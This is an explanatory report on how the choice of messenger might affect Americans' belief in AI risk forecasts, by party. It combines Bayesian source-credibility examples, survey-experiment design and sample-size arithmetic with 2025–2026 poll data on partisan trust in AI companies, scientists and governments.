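# Who should deliver AI risk forecasts to a politically divided public

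## What is a messenger effect, and how can an experiment detect one?

An AI risk forecast is a stated probability or date for a harmful or transformative development in artificial intelligence. Americans hear such forecasts from AI companies, scientists, governments, panels of forecasters, betting markets, and party or religious figures, and they often disagree about which to trust. A messenger, or source, is the person or body to which a text attributes a claim. The messenger effect is the difference in belief caused by changing the messenger while keeping the content of the claim the same. This effect may differ in size between Democrats and Republicans, and that difference is called an interaction effect.

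No known randomised experiment compares all of these messengers on a single AI risk claim. Researchers have run a few direct tests on AI, polls about trust, and experiments on climate change, vaccines, nuclear power and elections, most of them with American respondents. Polls measure stated trust, which is how much people say they trust a messenger. To learn whose warning would change people's minds, researchers have to keep the warning the same and vary who it is attributed to.

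### A forecast and the people who might deliver it

For example, in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute reports a survey it ran in May and June 2026. It asked how likely it is that, before the end of 2050, an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. The median answer was 62% among AI experts, 70% among superforecasters (people who made unusually accurate forecasts in past tournaments), and 35% among members of the public.

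Forecasts depend heavily on how the event is defined. The survey also included a question about an AI-related catastrophe in which more than a tenth of the people alive die within five years. The median expert gave this a 5% chance by 2050 if AI progresses rapidly and a 1% chance if it progresses slowly. "Experts think AI is dangerous" is not a forecast, because it is compatible with all of these numbers.

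An AI company that issues a forecast knows its own systems better than outsiders do, but it also earns money from them. Scientists speak individually or together, sometimes through a consensus message, which is a statement that most experts in a field agree on a claim. They also answer surveys. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a panel of 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. Governments speak through ministers, agencies and the reports they commission. In a forecasting panel, members make separate forecasts and an organiser combines them into one estimate. In a prediction market, also called a betting market, people bet on events and observers read the price as a probability. Party and religious figures usually claim no special knowledge of AI and rely on their standing with their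 followers.

Some messengers fit two of these descriptions. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues, 2026) is the latest volume in a series commissioned by the nations at the 2023 AI safety summit in Bletchley, England. Governments nominated an advisory panel, but independent experts had full discretion over the content. A newspaper could truthfully call the volume a report by scientists or a government-commissioned report, and readers might react differently to each label.

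### Four reasons to believe a messenger

Expertise and trustworthiness are the two obvious traits that could make a messenger more persuasive. *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision* (Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch, 2020) defines expertise as the capacity to give accurate information on a topic, and trustworthiness as the intention to give it. A messenger can have one without the other. An AI company's chief scientist may have great expertise but a commercial reason to slant what they say, while a parish priest may be scrupulously honest but know nothing about machine learning.

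Shared identity means that the messenger belongs to the listener's party, faith or other group, or visibly holds the same values. Choosing a messenger on those grounds is called matching. A listener may treat a shared party as a sign of honesty, or may simply prefer to hear things from their own side. The second motive seems to be real. In *Group Identity and Belief Formation* (Bauer, Chen and colleagues, 2023), participants in a guessing game about coloured marbles still favoured their own party's guesses after learning that both parties guessed equally well.

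The fourth reason is surprise. A messenger is unexpected when it makes a claim against its own interest or its side's usual position, as when a company warns that its product is dangerous. A numerical example is the easiest way to see why this should help.

### How far should a warning move a listener?

Suppose a listener thinks a claim about AI has a 5% chance of being true, and then a source warns that it is true. To revise that estimate using Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, the listener must also estimate how likely the source would be to give this warning if the claim were true, and how likely if it were false. *Argument Content and Argument Source* (Hahn, Harris and Corner, 2009) applies the theorem to sources in this way.

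If 50 of 1,000 such claims are true, a source that warns with probability 0.8 when a claim is true and 0.4 when it is false will issue warnings for 40 of the true claims and 380 of the 950 false ones. So 40 of its 420 warnings are correct, and hearing a warning should raise the listener's belief in the claim from 5% to about 9.5%. The other rows below change only the source.

| Chance of a warning if the claim is true | Chance of a warning if it is false | Belief after the warning (from 5%) |
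|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 9.5% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 5% |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 30% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.6% |

The ratio of the first column to the second, called the likelihood ratio, determines how much a warning should change a listener's belief. A source that is equally likely to warn whether the claim is true or false has a ratio of 1, so its warning should change nothing, however alarming it sounds. This applies both to an expert who always raises the alarm to win attention and to an honest person who is only guessing. The third row is the unexpected messenger. A company that loses sales by warning has little reason to warn falsely, so its warning carries more information. In the last row, the source warns more often when the claim is false, so a sensible listener believes the claim less after hearing the warning. This movement away from the claim is called backfire, as distinct from no change in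 belief.

These probabilities are the listener's estimates. One person may think that AI companies warn of danger because it makes their products sound powerful (0.8 and 0.8). Another may think that such warnings badly hurt the companies (0.8 and 0.1). After reading the same sentence from the same company, they end at 5% and 30%, and neither has reasoned badly. If the first view is common in one party and the second in the other, an experiment will find a large interaction between messenger and party.

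An experiment could also find a party difference in messenger effects when the parties agree completely about the messengers. Suppose everyone assigns the first row's numbers to source A and the third row's to source B. A listener who starts at 5% ends 20 points higher after hearing B than after hearing A. For a listener who starts at 30%, the gap is 31 points. So if Democrats and Republicans start with different beliefs about AI risk, a difference in their messenger effects, measured in percentage points, doesn't by itself show that they differ in trust.

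A warning also changes what the listener thinks of its source, which matters for forecasts that most people find far-fetched. Madsen and colleagues use a model from the philosophers Bovens and Hartmann in which a reliable source always reports the truth and an unreliable one answers at random. Suppose a listener thinks the claim is 5% likely to be true and the source is 60% likely to be reliable. In this model, one warning raises belief in the claim to about 17% but cuts belief in the source's reliability to about 13%, because a random answer is a more likely explanation for such an odd report. If a second, independent source that the listener considers equally reliable then gives the same warning, belief in the claim reaches about 46% and belief in the first source's reliability recovers to 34%. Madsen and colleagues found the same fall and recovery in their participants' ratings, which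 fell again when participants learned that the sources shared a background.

A warning is stronger evidence when people wouldn't expect it from that speaker, but it damages the speaker's credibility when the claim itself is surprising. An AI company's prediction that its own products will cause a catastrophe may well be surprising in both ways.

### Weight on advice

A forecast is a number, and a listener can move part of the way towards it. Weight on advice is the share of the distance between a person's first estimate and the forecast that the person moves after hearing it:

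weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (forecast − first estimate)

Someone who starts at 2%, hears a forecast of 20% and gives it a weight of 0.3 moves 30% of the 18-point gap, or 5.4 points, and ends at 7.4%. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the forecast, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it fully.

The average doesn't show how responses vary between people. An average of 0.3 could describe ten people who all end at 7.4%, or seven who stay at 2% and three who jump to 20%, because both groups have a mean of 7.4%. *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, a meta-analysis of 49 studies by Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, found that compromise was the most common response overall, but that in some studies more people declined the advice than compromised with it. A messenger who fully persuades a minority and moves no one else is very different from one who moves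 everyone part of the way, particularly if the minority all vote the same way.

A positive weight can also mean less worry. A person who starts at 50%, hears a forecast of 20% and drops to 41% has given the forecast a weight of 0.3 as well. Some members of the public surely start above the experts' 5% for a mass-death catastrophe, and a persuasive expert would make them less worried. Researchers often record a move away from the forecast as a weight of zero, which would hide any backfire.

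### The clean design

The cleanest test is a survey experiment, a survey that randomly assigns respondents to see different versions of a text. Here, everyone reads the same passage containing the forecast, but software randomly picks which messenger's name each respondent sees on it. Respondents then give their own probability for the event, and the researcher compares the average answer under each name, separately for Republicans and Democrats. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything except the name, so a difference larger than chance would produce must come from the name.

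In a classic experiment, Hovland and Weiss (1951, *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*) gave Yale history students a booklet of four short articles with the supposed source printed at the end of each. One article, on whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine, named either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, as its source. The students had given their opinions five days earlier, in what they took to be an unrelated survey. They learned about as many facts from trusted sources as from distrusted ones, but the net share who changed their opinion towards the article's was 23% with trusted sources and 6.6% with distrusted ones.

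Those results rest on 61 students at one university. When Hovland and Weiss asked again after four weeks, the gap had disappeared, with a net shift of about 12% for trusted sources and 14% for distrusted ones. Most survey experiments measure belief within minutes, so they can't show whether a messenger effect lasts. Hovland and Weiss also concede in a footnote that they had no neutral baseline. Oppenheimer's name may have helped, or *Pravda*'s name may have hurt and any ordinary byline would have done as well as his.

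### What usually goes wrong

Experiments still commonly lack a baseline. A full design needs one group that reads the forecast with no name attached and another that reads nothing about AI. Comparing these two groups shows the effect of the forecast itself, and comparing the unattributed version with each named one shows which messengers help and which do harm. Even the unattributed version is not perfectly neutral, since readers may imagine a source.

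Often the message changes along with the messenger. If a journalist noticed that readers found "superforecasters say 70%" more alarming than "experts say 62%", the journalist couldn't tell whether the source or the higher number caused the difference. An experiment that compares a real speech by a senator with a real blog post by a scientist has the same problem, because the two also differ in tone, length and argument, and any of these could explain a difference in how people respond.

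Some studies ask respondents only how credible the messenger seemed and treat the answer as a measure of persuasion. Clemm von Hohenberg and Guess (2022), in *When Do Sources Persuade?*, show why this can mislead. They invented a news outlet, 24hr Nation, and told some American respondents that it had won an award for independent journalism and others that it had won an "Ignoble Press Award". Trust in the outlet clearly differed between the groups, and still did about six days later. But the outlet's reputation did not consistently change how persuasive its opinion pieces were. It made a difference to some arguments on guns and tariffs, but no detectable difference on a less partisan question about subsidies for shorter working hours.

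Real sources also pose a problem because respondents already know them. A well-known name brings familiarity, partisan associations and a record of past statements along with its credibility, and the experimenter can't tell which of these influenced respondents. Respondents who already know that a famous scientist fears AI may also have taken that into account long before the survey, so the name adds little. To avoid these problems, Clemm von Hohenberg and Guess (2021) invented an outlet. They tested several made-up names on 450 people and chose the one that best combined being unfamiliar with seeming politically neutral.

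For AI risk, the practical question is how people respond to a real company or bishop with an existing reputation, and an experiment with invented messengers can't show that. Clemm von Hohenberg and Guess concede that a credible source with no political colour may hardly exist outside the laboratory. Using real messengers addresses this problem but reveals less about why a messenger worked. It also requires a claim that each messenger has plausibly made, or respondents will suspect a fake. Truthful relabelling, which Bengio and colleagues' volume allows, is one of the few ways to use real names without deceiving anybody.

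### How many people does it take?

Testing whether a messenger effect differs by party requires a larger sample than most studies have. The arithmetic follows *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (Gelman, 2023).

Suppose respondents state their belief on a scale from 0 to 100, and their answers have a standard deviation (a measure of spread around the average) of 25 points. Half of N respondents see one messenger and half see the other. The standard error of the difference between the two groups' averages, the typical size of the error due to chance, is 2 × 25 ÷ √N. An experiment has 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result when the effect is real, if the true effect is 2.8 standard errors from zero. Detecting a 3-point messenger effect with that power therefore takes about 2,200 respondents, the N that solves 3 = 2.8 × 50 ÷ √N.

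To test whether the messenger effect differs by party, we split the same people into four groups, two messengers by two parties. If the parties are equal in size, the standard error doubles to 4 × 25 ÷ √N, and it takes about 8,700 people to detect a 3-point interaction, such as a messenger effect of 4.5 points among Democrats and 1.5 among Republicans. Gelman thinks it is more reasonable to expect an interaction half as large as the average effect. Here that would be 1.5 points, and the study would need about 35,000 people. That is 16 times the sample needed to detect the 3-point average effect, which explains the 16 in the title.

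A study with 2,200 respondents would have only a 10% chance of detecting that smaller interaction. The estimates that did reach significance would on average be more than three times too large, because only exaggerated estimates would be large enough to be significant. A null result would also be weak evidence, because the margin of error on the interaction is about 4 points either way, and the true difference between the parties could be larger than the messenger effect itself. Clemm von Hohenberg and Guess, who planned for 2,500 respondents and had 1,635 by their last wave, acknowledge that they may have lacked the power to detect some of the interactions they were looking for.

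A mixed design compares groups but also measures each person more than once. In simulations reported in *How many participants do I need to test an interaction?* (Sommet, Weissman and colleagues, 2022), such a design raised power by 75% with no extra participants. A messenger experiment could use this design by asking for beliefs before and after the forecast, which would also show whether the parties started with different beliefs. But respondents may guess the purpose and try to look consistent, which is presumably why Hovland and Weiss used a disguised survey five days ahead.

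A large sample can show precisely how differently Republicans and Democrats respond, but it can't show that partisanship is the reason, because people choose their party and the two groups also differ in age, religion and much else. The figure of 8,700 respondents covers only two messengers. Comparing all six kinds plus an unattributed version, with the same chance of detecting a 3-point party difference between any two of them, would require about 30,000.

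## How far do Republicans and Democrats differ on AI risk and on whom they trust about it?

In polls, Democrats and Republicans were about equally worried about AI in 2025, but by September 2026 they were roughly 25 points apart on some questions. Majorities of both parties doubt AI companies and the federal government, and Democrats are now more doubtful of both than Republicans are. Adults as a whole trust scientists most, though the evidence by party is more limited.

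### How worried each party is

The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC polled 2,140 adults on 24–28 September 2026, and 64% thought AI was developing too fast. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about three-quarters of Democrats held this view, but only about half of Republicans did. About eight in ten adults, including most Republicans and most Democrats, said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Republicans were more likely to stress economic growth and competition with China, while Democrats were more likely to stress environmental harm.

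*The Economist* and the polling company YouGov found a similar gap that month with a different question. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, against 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. The Economist/YouGov (2026) tables for the same dates, 18–21 September, cover 1,401 registered voters.

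Other September polls asked about the worst outcomes. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. More of them worried about people using AI to harm humanity (52%) than about AI agents doing so on their own (33%). According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and they want to slow development rather than stop it.

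Fewer Americans expect extinction than the 73% who are concerned about it. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June, 27% said extinction was likely (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). At about the same time, YouGov (2026) asked Americans about a stronger claim, that if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die. Only 22% agreed and 50% disagreed. So the share of Americans who fear that AI will kill everyone ranges from about a fifth to three-quarters, depending on whether the pollster asks about concern, likelihood or near certainty.

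Only 6% of the voters in Jain's poll named AI as one of their top two issues. Opinions also shift from one interview to the next. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a panel answered the same questions in February–March and again in June–July. The correlation between people's two answers about AI's effect on the country was 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same relative position. Careless answering explains some of the change, but the public doesn't seem to have settled convictions about AI.

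### Why do two surveys disagree about the party gap?

A University of Wisconsin–Madison survey appears to contradict YouGov's findings. In *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) asked 2,519 adults how risky AI would be for society, on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "very". Republicans and Democrats gave almost identical answers, and the researchers describe AI as a relatively nonpartisan issue.

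The Wisconsin report's lenient cut-off does not seem to explain why its partisan gap is so much smaller than YouGov's, which is 24 points. In the report's headline comparison, 85.2% of Democrats and 84.2% of Republicans thought AI at least somewhat risky. Counting everyone who is at least somewhat worried could hide a difference if Democrats worry more intensely. But the gap hardly grows when we count only the top two answers, which 48.7% of Democrats and 47.0% of Republicans chose.

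A party gap in the very top answer alone seems unlikely, though the Wisconsin tables don't split that answer by party. Only 19.9% of all Wisconsin respondents chose it, while 48.6% chose one of the top two. If YouGov's three party groups were about equal in size, some 42% of its respondents called the risks very serious, which is much closer to the share for Wisconsin's top two. For the parties to differ by 24 points on the top answer but be level on the top two combined, the share choosing the second-highest answer would have to be about 22 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, and people's answers don't usually spread over a scale that way.

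Chance can't explain the 22-point difference between the two surveys' party gaps either. If each party made up about a third of each sample, the margin of error on the party gap would be about 5 points in the Wisconsin survey and 6 in YouGov's, or a little more after weighting.

The remaining possible explanations are the sample, the wording and the date. Registered voters follow politics more closely than other adults and may know better what their side thinks. The Wisconsin team had respondents read a description of AI that mentioned photo apps and film recommendations alongside medical research and military uses, which may have made them think of milder risks. The report came out in June 2026, but respondents answered on 7–16 October 2025, almost a year before YouGov's poll.

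The date has the most evidence behind it, because another pollster had found the same balance in 2025. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 adults from June 2025, in which 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. Pew recruits respondents by randomly sampling home addresses and asked a quite different question, so Wisconsin's result is hard to dismiss as a quirk of its panel.

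The Pew series also shows that Republicans used to be more worried about AI than Democrats. In 2023, 59% of Republicans were more concerned than excited, compared with 46% of Democrats. Over the next two years, concern fell among Republicans and rose among Democrats until the two shares were about equal.

In 2026 the parties began to diverge in the opposite direction, with Democrats more negative about AI than Republicans. In the spring, 45% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans in the Annenberg panel expected AI's impact on the country to be negative. A May poll by YouGov (2026) found Democrats 9 points more likely than Republicans to say AI was moving too fast. The gap was 5 points when YouGov asked a similar question three weeks later. The table lists these results by fieldwork date.

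| Fieldwork | Poll | Answer counted | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Anderson and Bishop | More concerned than excited | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| October 2025 | Eom and colleagues | Top two of five levels of risk | 48.7% | 47.0% | 1.7 |
| February–March 2026 | Annenberg Public Policy Center | Negative impact on the US | 45% | 38% | 7 |
| 9–11 May 2026 | YouGov | Moving too fast | 77% | 68% | 9 |
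| 29 May–1 June 2026 | YouGov | Advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% | 5 |
| June–July 2026 | Annenberg Public Policy Center | Negative impact on the US | 41% | 36% | 5 |
| 18–21 September 2026 | YouGov | Risks very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| 24–28 September 2026 | Ortutay and Sanders | Developing too fast | about 75% | about 50% | about 25 |

Most likely, a small gap opened in early 2026 and widened sharply between July and September. Two pollsters with different questions and samples found the September gap, so it probably isn't an artifact of one poll. But no pollster in the table asked the same question before and after the summer. The Annenberg panel is the closest to a controlled comparison, since 1,241 of its members answered in both spring and July, and its gap didn't grow over that period. Pew and Annenberg count independents who lean towards a party with that party, whereas YouGov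 reports independents separately. Leaners tend to be less partisan, so the older gaps in the table may be a little too small.

Republicans and Democrats were already divided over AI policy before they divided over how much to worry about AI. In the Annenberg panel's first wave, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. By the summer, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said so. Most Republicans wanted more regulation, but the 22-point gap between the parties that summer was far larger than the gap in how the same people expected AI to turn out.

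At least until the summer, views of AI differed more by how much people used it than by party. In June and July, 54% of people who hadn't used AI in the past month expected it to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. That gap of 25 points was five times the 5-point gap between the parties.

### What the party leaders say

Ortutay and Sanders report that President Trump opposes slowing AI development because he thinks China would gain an advantage. By September 2026, leaders of the companies building the most advanced models were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. Republicans were therefore hearing conflicting advice from industry leaders and their own president. Trump's administration has also favoured deregulation and reversed earlier federal oversight measures, according to The Washington Times (2026). The Democrats, who are out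 of the White House, have no single figure who can speak for the party in the same way.

The timing suggests that Republicans took a cue from Trump. In May, about two-thirds of them told YouGov that AI was moving too fast. In September, only about half told AP-NORC the same, while the Democratic figure was close to its May level. If the change was real, it was almost entirely among Republicans, as we'd expect if they were following Trump. But polls from two companies can't establish the cause, and Republicans might have become more worried about China independently of Trump.

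Even then, about half of Republicans disagreed with Trump about the pace. His argument had little support among voters to begin with. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach to AI, and two in ten wanted rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Republicans were more open to speed than Democrats.

Voters don't seem to regard either party as an authority on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, only about half of Republicans and half of Democrats said their own party was better equipped to handle the issue, and roughly three in ten in each party said neither was. Among all adults, about four in ten trusted neither party on AI, and 67% disapproved of how Trump was handling it. In a poll that The Washington Times (2026) covered in March, 20% of voters thought Republicans were better on AI policy, 19% chose Democrats and 33% called both inadequate.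 A party leader who delivers an AI risk forecast will therefore face doubt from many of their own party's voters.

### Trust in AI companies

Most Americans distrust AI companies. In the Quinnipiac poll, 24% had some or a lot of trust in the companies' leaders, and 45% had none.

In 2024, nearly equal shares of Republicans (60%) and Democrats (59%) told Pew that they had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. By February 2026, the share had fallen to 53% among Republicans and risen to 65% among Democrats, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 adults. The overall share was 59% both times, so it does not reflect these changes.

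Republicans are more likely than Democrats to trust businesses to use AI responsibly, but that trust may be slipping. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), which asked about businesses in general, found that 35% of Republicans trusted them to do so, the highest share of any political group. That was down from 41% a year earlier, the largest drop of any group.

The party gap in reputation varies widely by company. In the Axios Harris Poll 100, which ranks the reputations of the most visible brands in America, OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher by May 2026 (Axios, 2026). The gaps for Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok had also widened, while Anthropic's was 1 point. Anthropic ranked 15th overall and OpenAI ranked 68th.

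Anthropic's small partisan gap is surprising because the company had quarrelled publicly with a Republican administration, which might have turned Republicans against it and Democrats towards it. Anthropic refused to let the government use its technology for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. The Washington Times notes that 2026 was Anthropic's first year in the ranking, so nobody knows what its gap was before the quarrel. A reputation score also covers much more than whether people would believe a company about danger, since someone can admire a firm's products and still think its warnings are marketing.

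The label "an AI company" is therefore too vague for an experiment. Some respondents may picture OpenAI and others Anthropic, and trust in the two companies divides very differently by party.

### Trust in scientists

Scientists rank first when pollsters compare them with other messengers. In Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026), 54% of adults trusted independent scientists a lot or some to make decisions about AI, compared with 41% for state governments and 36% for Congress. Only 13% trusted AI company CEOs a lot, and 34% didn't trust them at all. Morning Consult interviewed 1,501 adults for the poll in May. The network is a policy forum that released the results on the day of its annual gala, whose sponsors included Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft.

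The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, has published a survey with a similar result. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) asked 2,000 adults in September and October 2025 whom they trusted most for guidance on AI safety. University AI researchers ranked first, followed by international bodies, AI researchers at non-profits and independent technology journalists. One in five trusted nobody. The questionnaire's description of superhuman AI included critics' warnings of "extreme risks", which may have made independent experts more appealing. Still, an industry-sponsored forum and a group campaigning against the industry's current course are unlikely to be biased in the same direction, and both found that people trusted scientists most.

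The slides give only partial evidence about party differences, not a full breakdown. Republican women (31%) and conservatives (29%) were among the groups most likely to trust no one, so researchers may start with a smaller audience on the right. But the people most willing to see expert-level AI developed under current conditions leaned Republican, and they also named university researchers among those they trusted on safety.

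*Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) compared how a national panel saw AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general between 2023 and 2025. Respondents rated each group on credibility, prudence, lack of bias, willingness to correct mistakes, and benefit to society or to people like themselves. Political ideology and media habits predicted views of AI scientists much less well than views of the other two groups. Walter says in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General* that AI "has not been politicized in the U.S., at least not yet".

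AI scientists also got the worst overall ratings of the three groups, mainly because people believed that AI science causes unintended consequences. Opinions didn't improve significantly between 2024 and 2025 as people grew used to the technology. This result differs from the polls in which scientists came first, but those polls compared scientists with politicians and CEOs, whereas Walter and colleagues compared AI scientists with other scientists. The labels differ too. An "independent scientist" or "university researcher" sounds like someone who checks on AI, while an "AI scientist" may be the person building it.

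The study ended before the parties drew apart in September 2026, so its reassuring result may be out of date. Eom and colleagues' October 2025 survey had already found that Republicans and Democrats agreed about the risks of AI but differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. In the same survey, 54.3% of Democrats and 44.6% of Republicans supported federal funding for AI research, a gap of almost 10 points, compared with 4 points for industry funding. Both questions were about the same technology, so who provides the money seems to explain some of the division.

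### Trust in governments, international bodies and journalists

Republicans and Democrats each trust the government more to regulate AI when their own party holds the presidency. In 2024, under a Democratic president, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats told Pew they had little or no confidence that the US government would regulate AI effectively. In February 2026, under a Republican president, the share had fallen to 61% among Republicans and risen to 74% among Democrats. Many people would therefore see a forecast from "the US government" as coming from a different messenger each time the White House changed party.

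Small differences in wording also matter. Anderson and Bishop report that in a March 2025 survey of 3,605 adults, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted "the U.S." to regulate AI effectively, while 38% and 56% did not. Eleven months later, far more people in both parties lacked confidence in the US *government* to do so. Some of that may be a real decline in trust, but the overall share lacking confidence in the government rose by only 5 points in two years, so people probably trust their country more than its government.

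International bodies came second in the Future of Life Institute's survey, but a forecast from abroad might not avoid American party politics, because trust in the European Union differs by party. In the March 2025 survey, 54% of Democrats trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with about a third of Republicans. Democrats trusted the EU more than the United States. Most people in both parties distrusted China, including 81% of Republicans and 73% of Democrats. Respondents gave no view on an international panel of scientists, which might do better than a foreign government or a bloc of them.

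Nearly all these questions are about regulating AI, which is a different task from giving accurate information about it. Few adults place much trust in information from the federal government. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) found that the share with a great deal or quite a bit of trust in the government's information on health care had fallen from 26% to 16% since 2024, and on the environment from 21% to 12%. The survey didn't ask about information on AI risk, and people might trust a technical agency more than the government as a whole.

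The evidence on journalists is the most limited. Independent technology journalists came fourth in the Future of Life Institute's survey, but they are a specialised group, so the result is weak evidence about trust in a newspaper or television network that one party already dislikes.

### Trust by party, messenger by messenger

The table below gives the figures. Some rows measure trust and others distrust, so a high number does not always mean more trust. An empty cell means none of these polls has the figure.

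| Messenger | Poll | Answer counted | Republicans | Democrats | All adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US AI companies | Pew Research Center, February 2026 | Little or no confidence they will develop and use AI responsibly | 53% | 65% | 59% |
| Leaders of AI companies | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | A lot of trust or some | | | 24% |
| Independent scientists | Washington AI Network, May 2026 | Trusted a lot or some to make decisions about AI | | | 54% |
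| University AI researchers | Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | Most trusted for guidance on AI safety | | | First |
| US government | Pew Research Center, February 2026 | Little or no confidence it will regulate AI effectively | 61% | 74% | 67% |
| European Union | Anderson and Bishop, March 2025 | Trusted to regulate AI effectively | about 33% | 54% | |
| China | Anderson and Bishop, March 2025 | Distrusted to regulate AI effectively | 81% | 73% | |
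| Technology journalists | Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | Most trusted for guidance on AI safety | | | Fourth |
| Respondent's own party | Ortutay and Sanders, September 2026 | Better equipped to handle AI | about 50% | about 50% | |
| Religious figures | | | | | |
| Forecasting panels | | | | | |
| Prediction markets | | | | | |

Most of the messengers with figures for both parties are institutions that make or regulate AI. The table has no figures by party for the scientists, forecasting panels and betting markets that produce forecasts.

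### Why stated trust may not predict persuasion

The messenger each party trusts most in polls may not be the best one to deliver a warning. In the experiment with the invented news outlet, a better reputation raised trust but didn't consistently make opinion pieces more persuasive. The polls also measure the wrong kind of trust. The strength of a warning as evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more likely the messenger would be to give it if the risk were real than if it weren't. Someone can therefore distrust a company in a way that makes its warnings more believable.

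Suppose a listener thinks AI companies habitually hide dangers. She estimates that a company would warn the public 20% of the time if a danger were real and 2% of the time if it weren't. She trusts scientists to speak up, and estimates that they would warn the public 80% of the time if the danger were real and 20% of the time if it weren't. If she starts with a 5% belief in the danger, a scientist's warning should raise it to about 17%, and a company's warning to about 34%. She would truthfully tell a pollster that she trusts scientists and distrusts companies, but the company's warning would raise her belief more. A listener who sees such warnings as advertising would also tell the pollster that he distrusts companies, but he would learn almost nothing from the company's warning.

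People may also use a trust question to express a general political feeling. Pew's figures on government regulation reversed after a change of president, and millions of people probably hadn't carefully reassessed the regulators in between. A Democrat who says she has no confidence in the government may mean that she dislikes Trump. She might still believe a specific forecast from a federal laboratory, especially one the president would dislike.

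The parties' different starting beliefs also make it harder to compare how much a messenger persuades each side. Since 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans already call AI's risks very serious, a trusted scientist who says the same might change more Republicans' minds simply because more of them have yet to be convinced.

In a poll that ended on 1 June, YouGov showed Americans statements about AI adapted from Pope Leo XIV, company chiefs and critics, without naming any of them. One of the pope's statements was that AI doesn't know what love, work, friendship or responsibility mean, and 83% agreed. People with an unfavourable view of the pope agreed with his statements about as often as people who liked him. But YouGov didn't show anyone the statements with his name attached, so it is unknown whether naming him would have raised or lowered agreement.

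## Does a forecast change beliefs, whoever delivers it?

People who read a warning about AI usually become somewhat more worried about it. Researchers have found much less change in when people expect AI to take jobs, or in what they want governments to do. This evidence comes from two sets of survey experiments and several weaker studies that questioned people before and after a warning. In two experiments on other political topics, changing the source of a text made little consistent difference to how much it persuaded people.

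### Forecasts with a date

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran the most direct test of an AI forecast's effect. They randomly assigned 2,440 US adults to a control group or to one of three texts forecasting job losses from "transformative AI" in 2026, 2030 or 2060 (UC Merced, *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, 2025). Every text described experts predicting that machine learning and robotics could replace workers in a wide range of jobs, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses (UC Merced, *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, 2025). Because the texts all cited experts and differed only in the date, the experiment can show whether a forecast changes beliefs but not whether the messenger matters.

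Taken together, the three forecasts modestly increased concern about unemployment caused by technology. Forecasts with earlier dates did not generally increase concern more than those with later dates. Respondents' own predictions of when automation would arrive changed only slightly, and their support for job retraining, limits on automation or a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) did not change. Menon and Zhang call Americans' beliefs about automation risks "stubborn".

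Oddly, the only date that significantly raised worry about job loss was 2060, when a respondent aged 45 would be 81. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found the distant date more credible, but the result could also be due to chance. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people, and a comparison of two groups would reliably detect only differences of about 0.16 standard deviations or more, which is 4 points on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25. When true effects are around that size or smaller, chance largely determines which ones reach significance. The significant result for 2060 therefore doesn't show that it raised worry more than the other two dates did.

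An early date could still persuade less than a later one. Suppose a woman expects AI to take her job in 2050. If she finds a forecast of 2030 fairly plausible and gives it a weight of 0.3, she moves her estimate 6 years earlier, to 2044. If she finds a forecast of 2026 absurd and gives it a weight of 0.05, she moves her estimate only about a year earlier. By the same logic, a forecast of 2060 should move her estimate later and make her less worried. So if the 2060 text did raise worry in people like her, it probably did so by making them think about losing their jobs rather than through its date.

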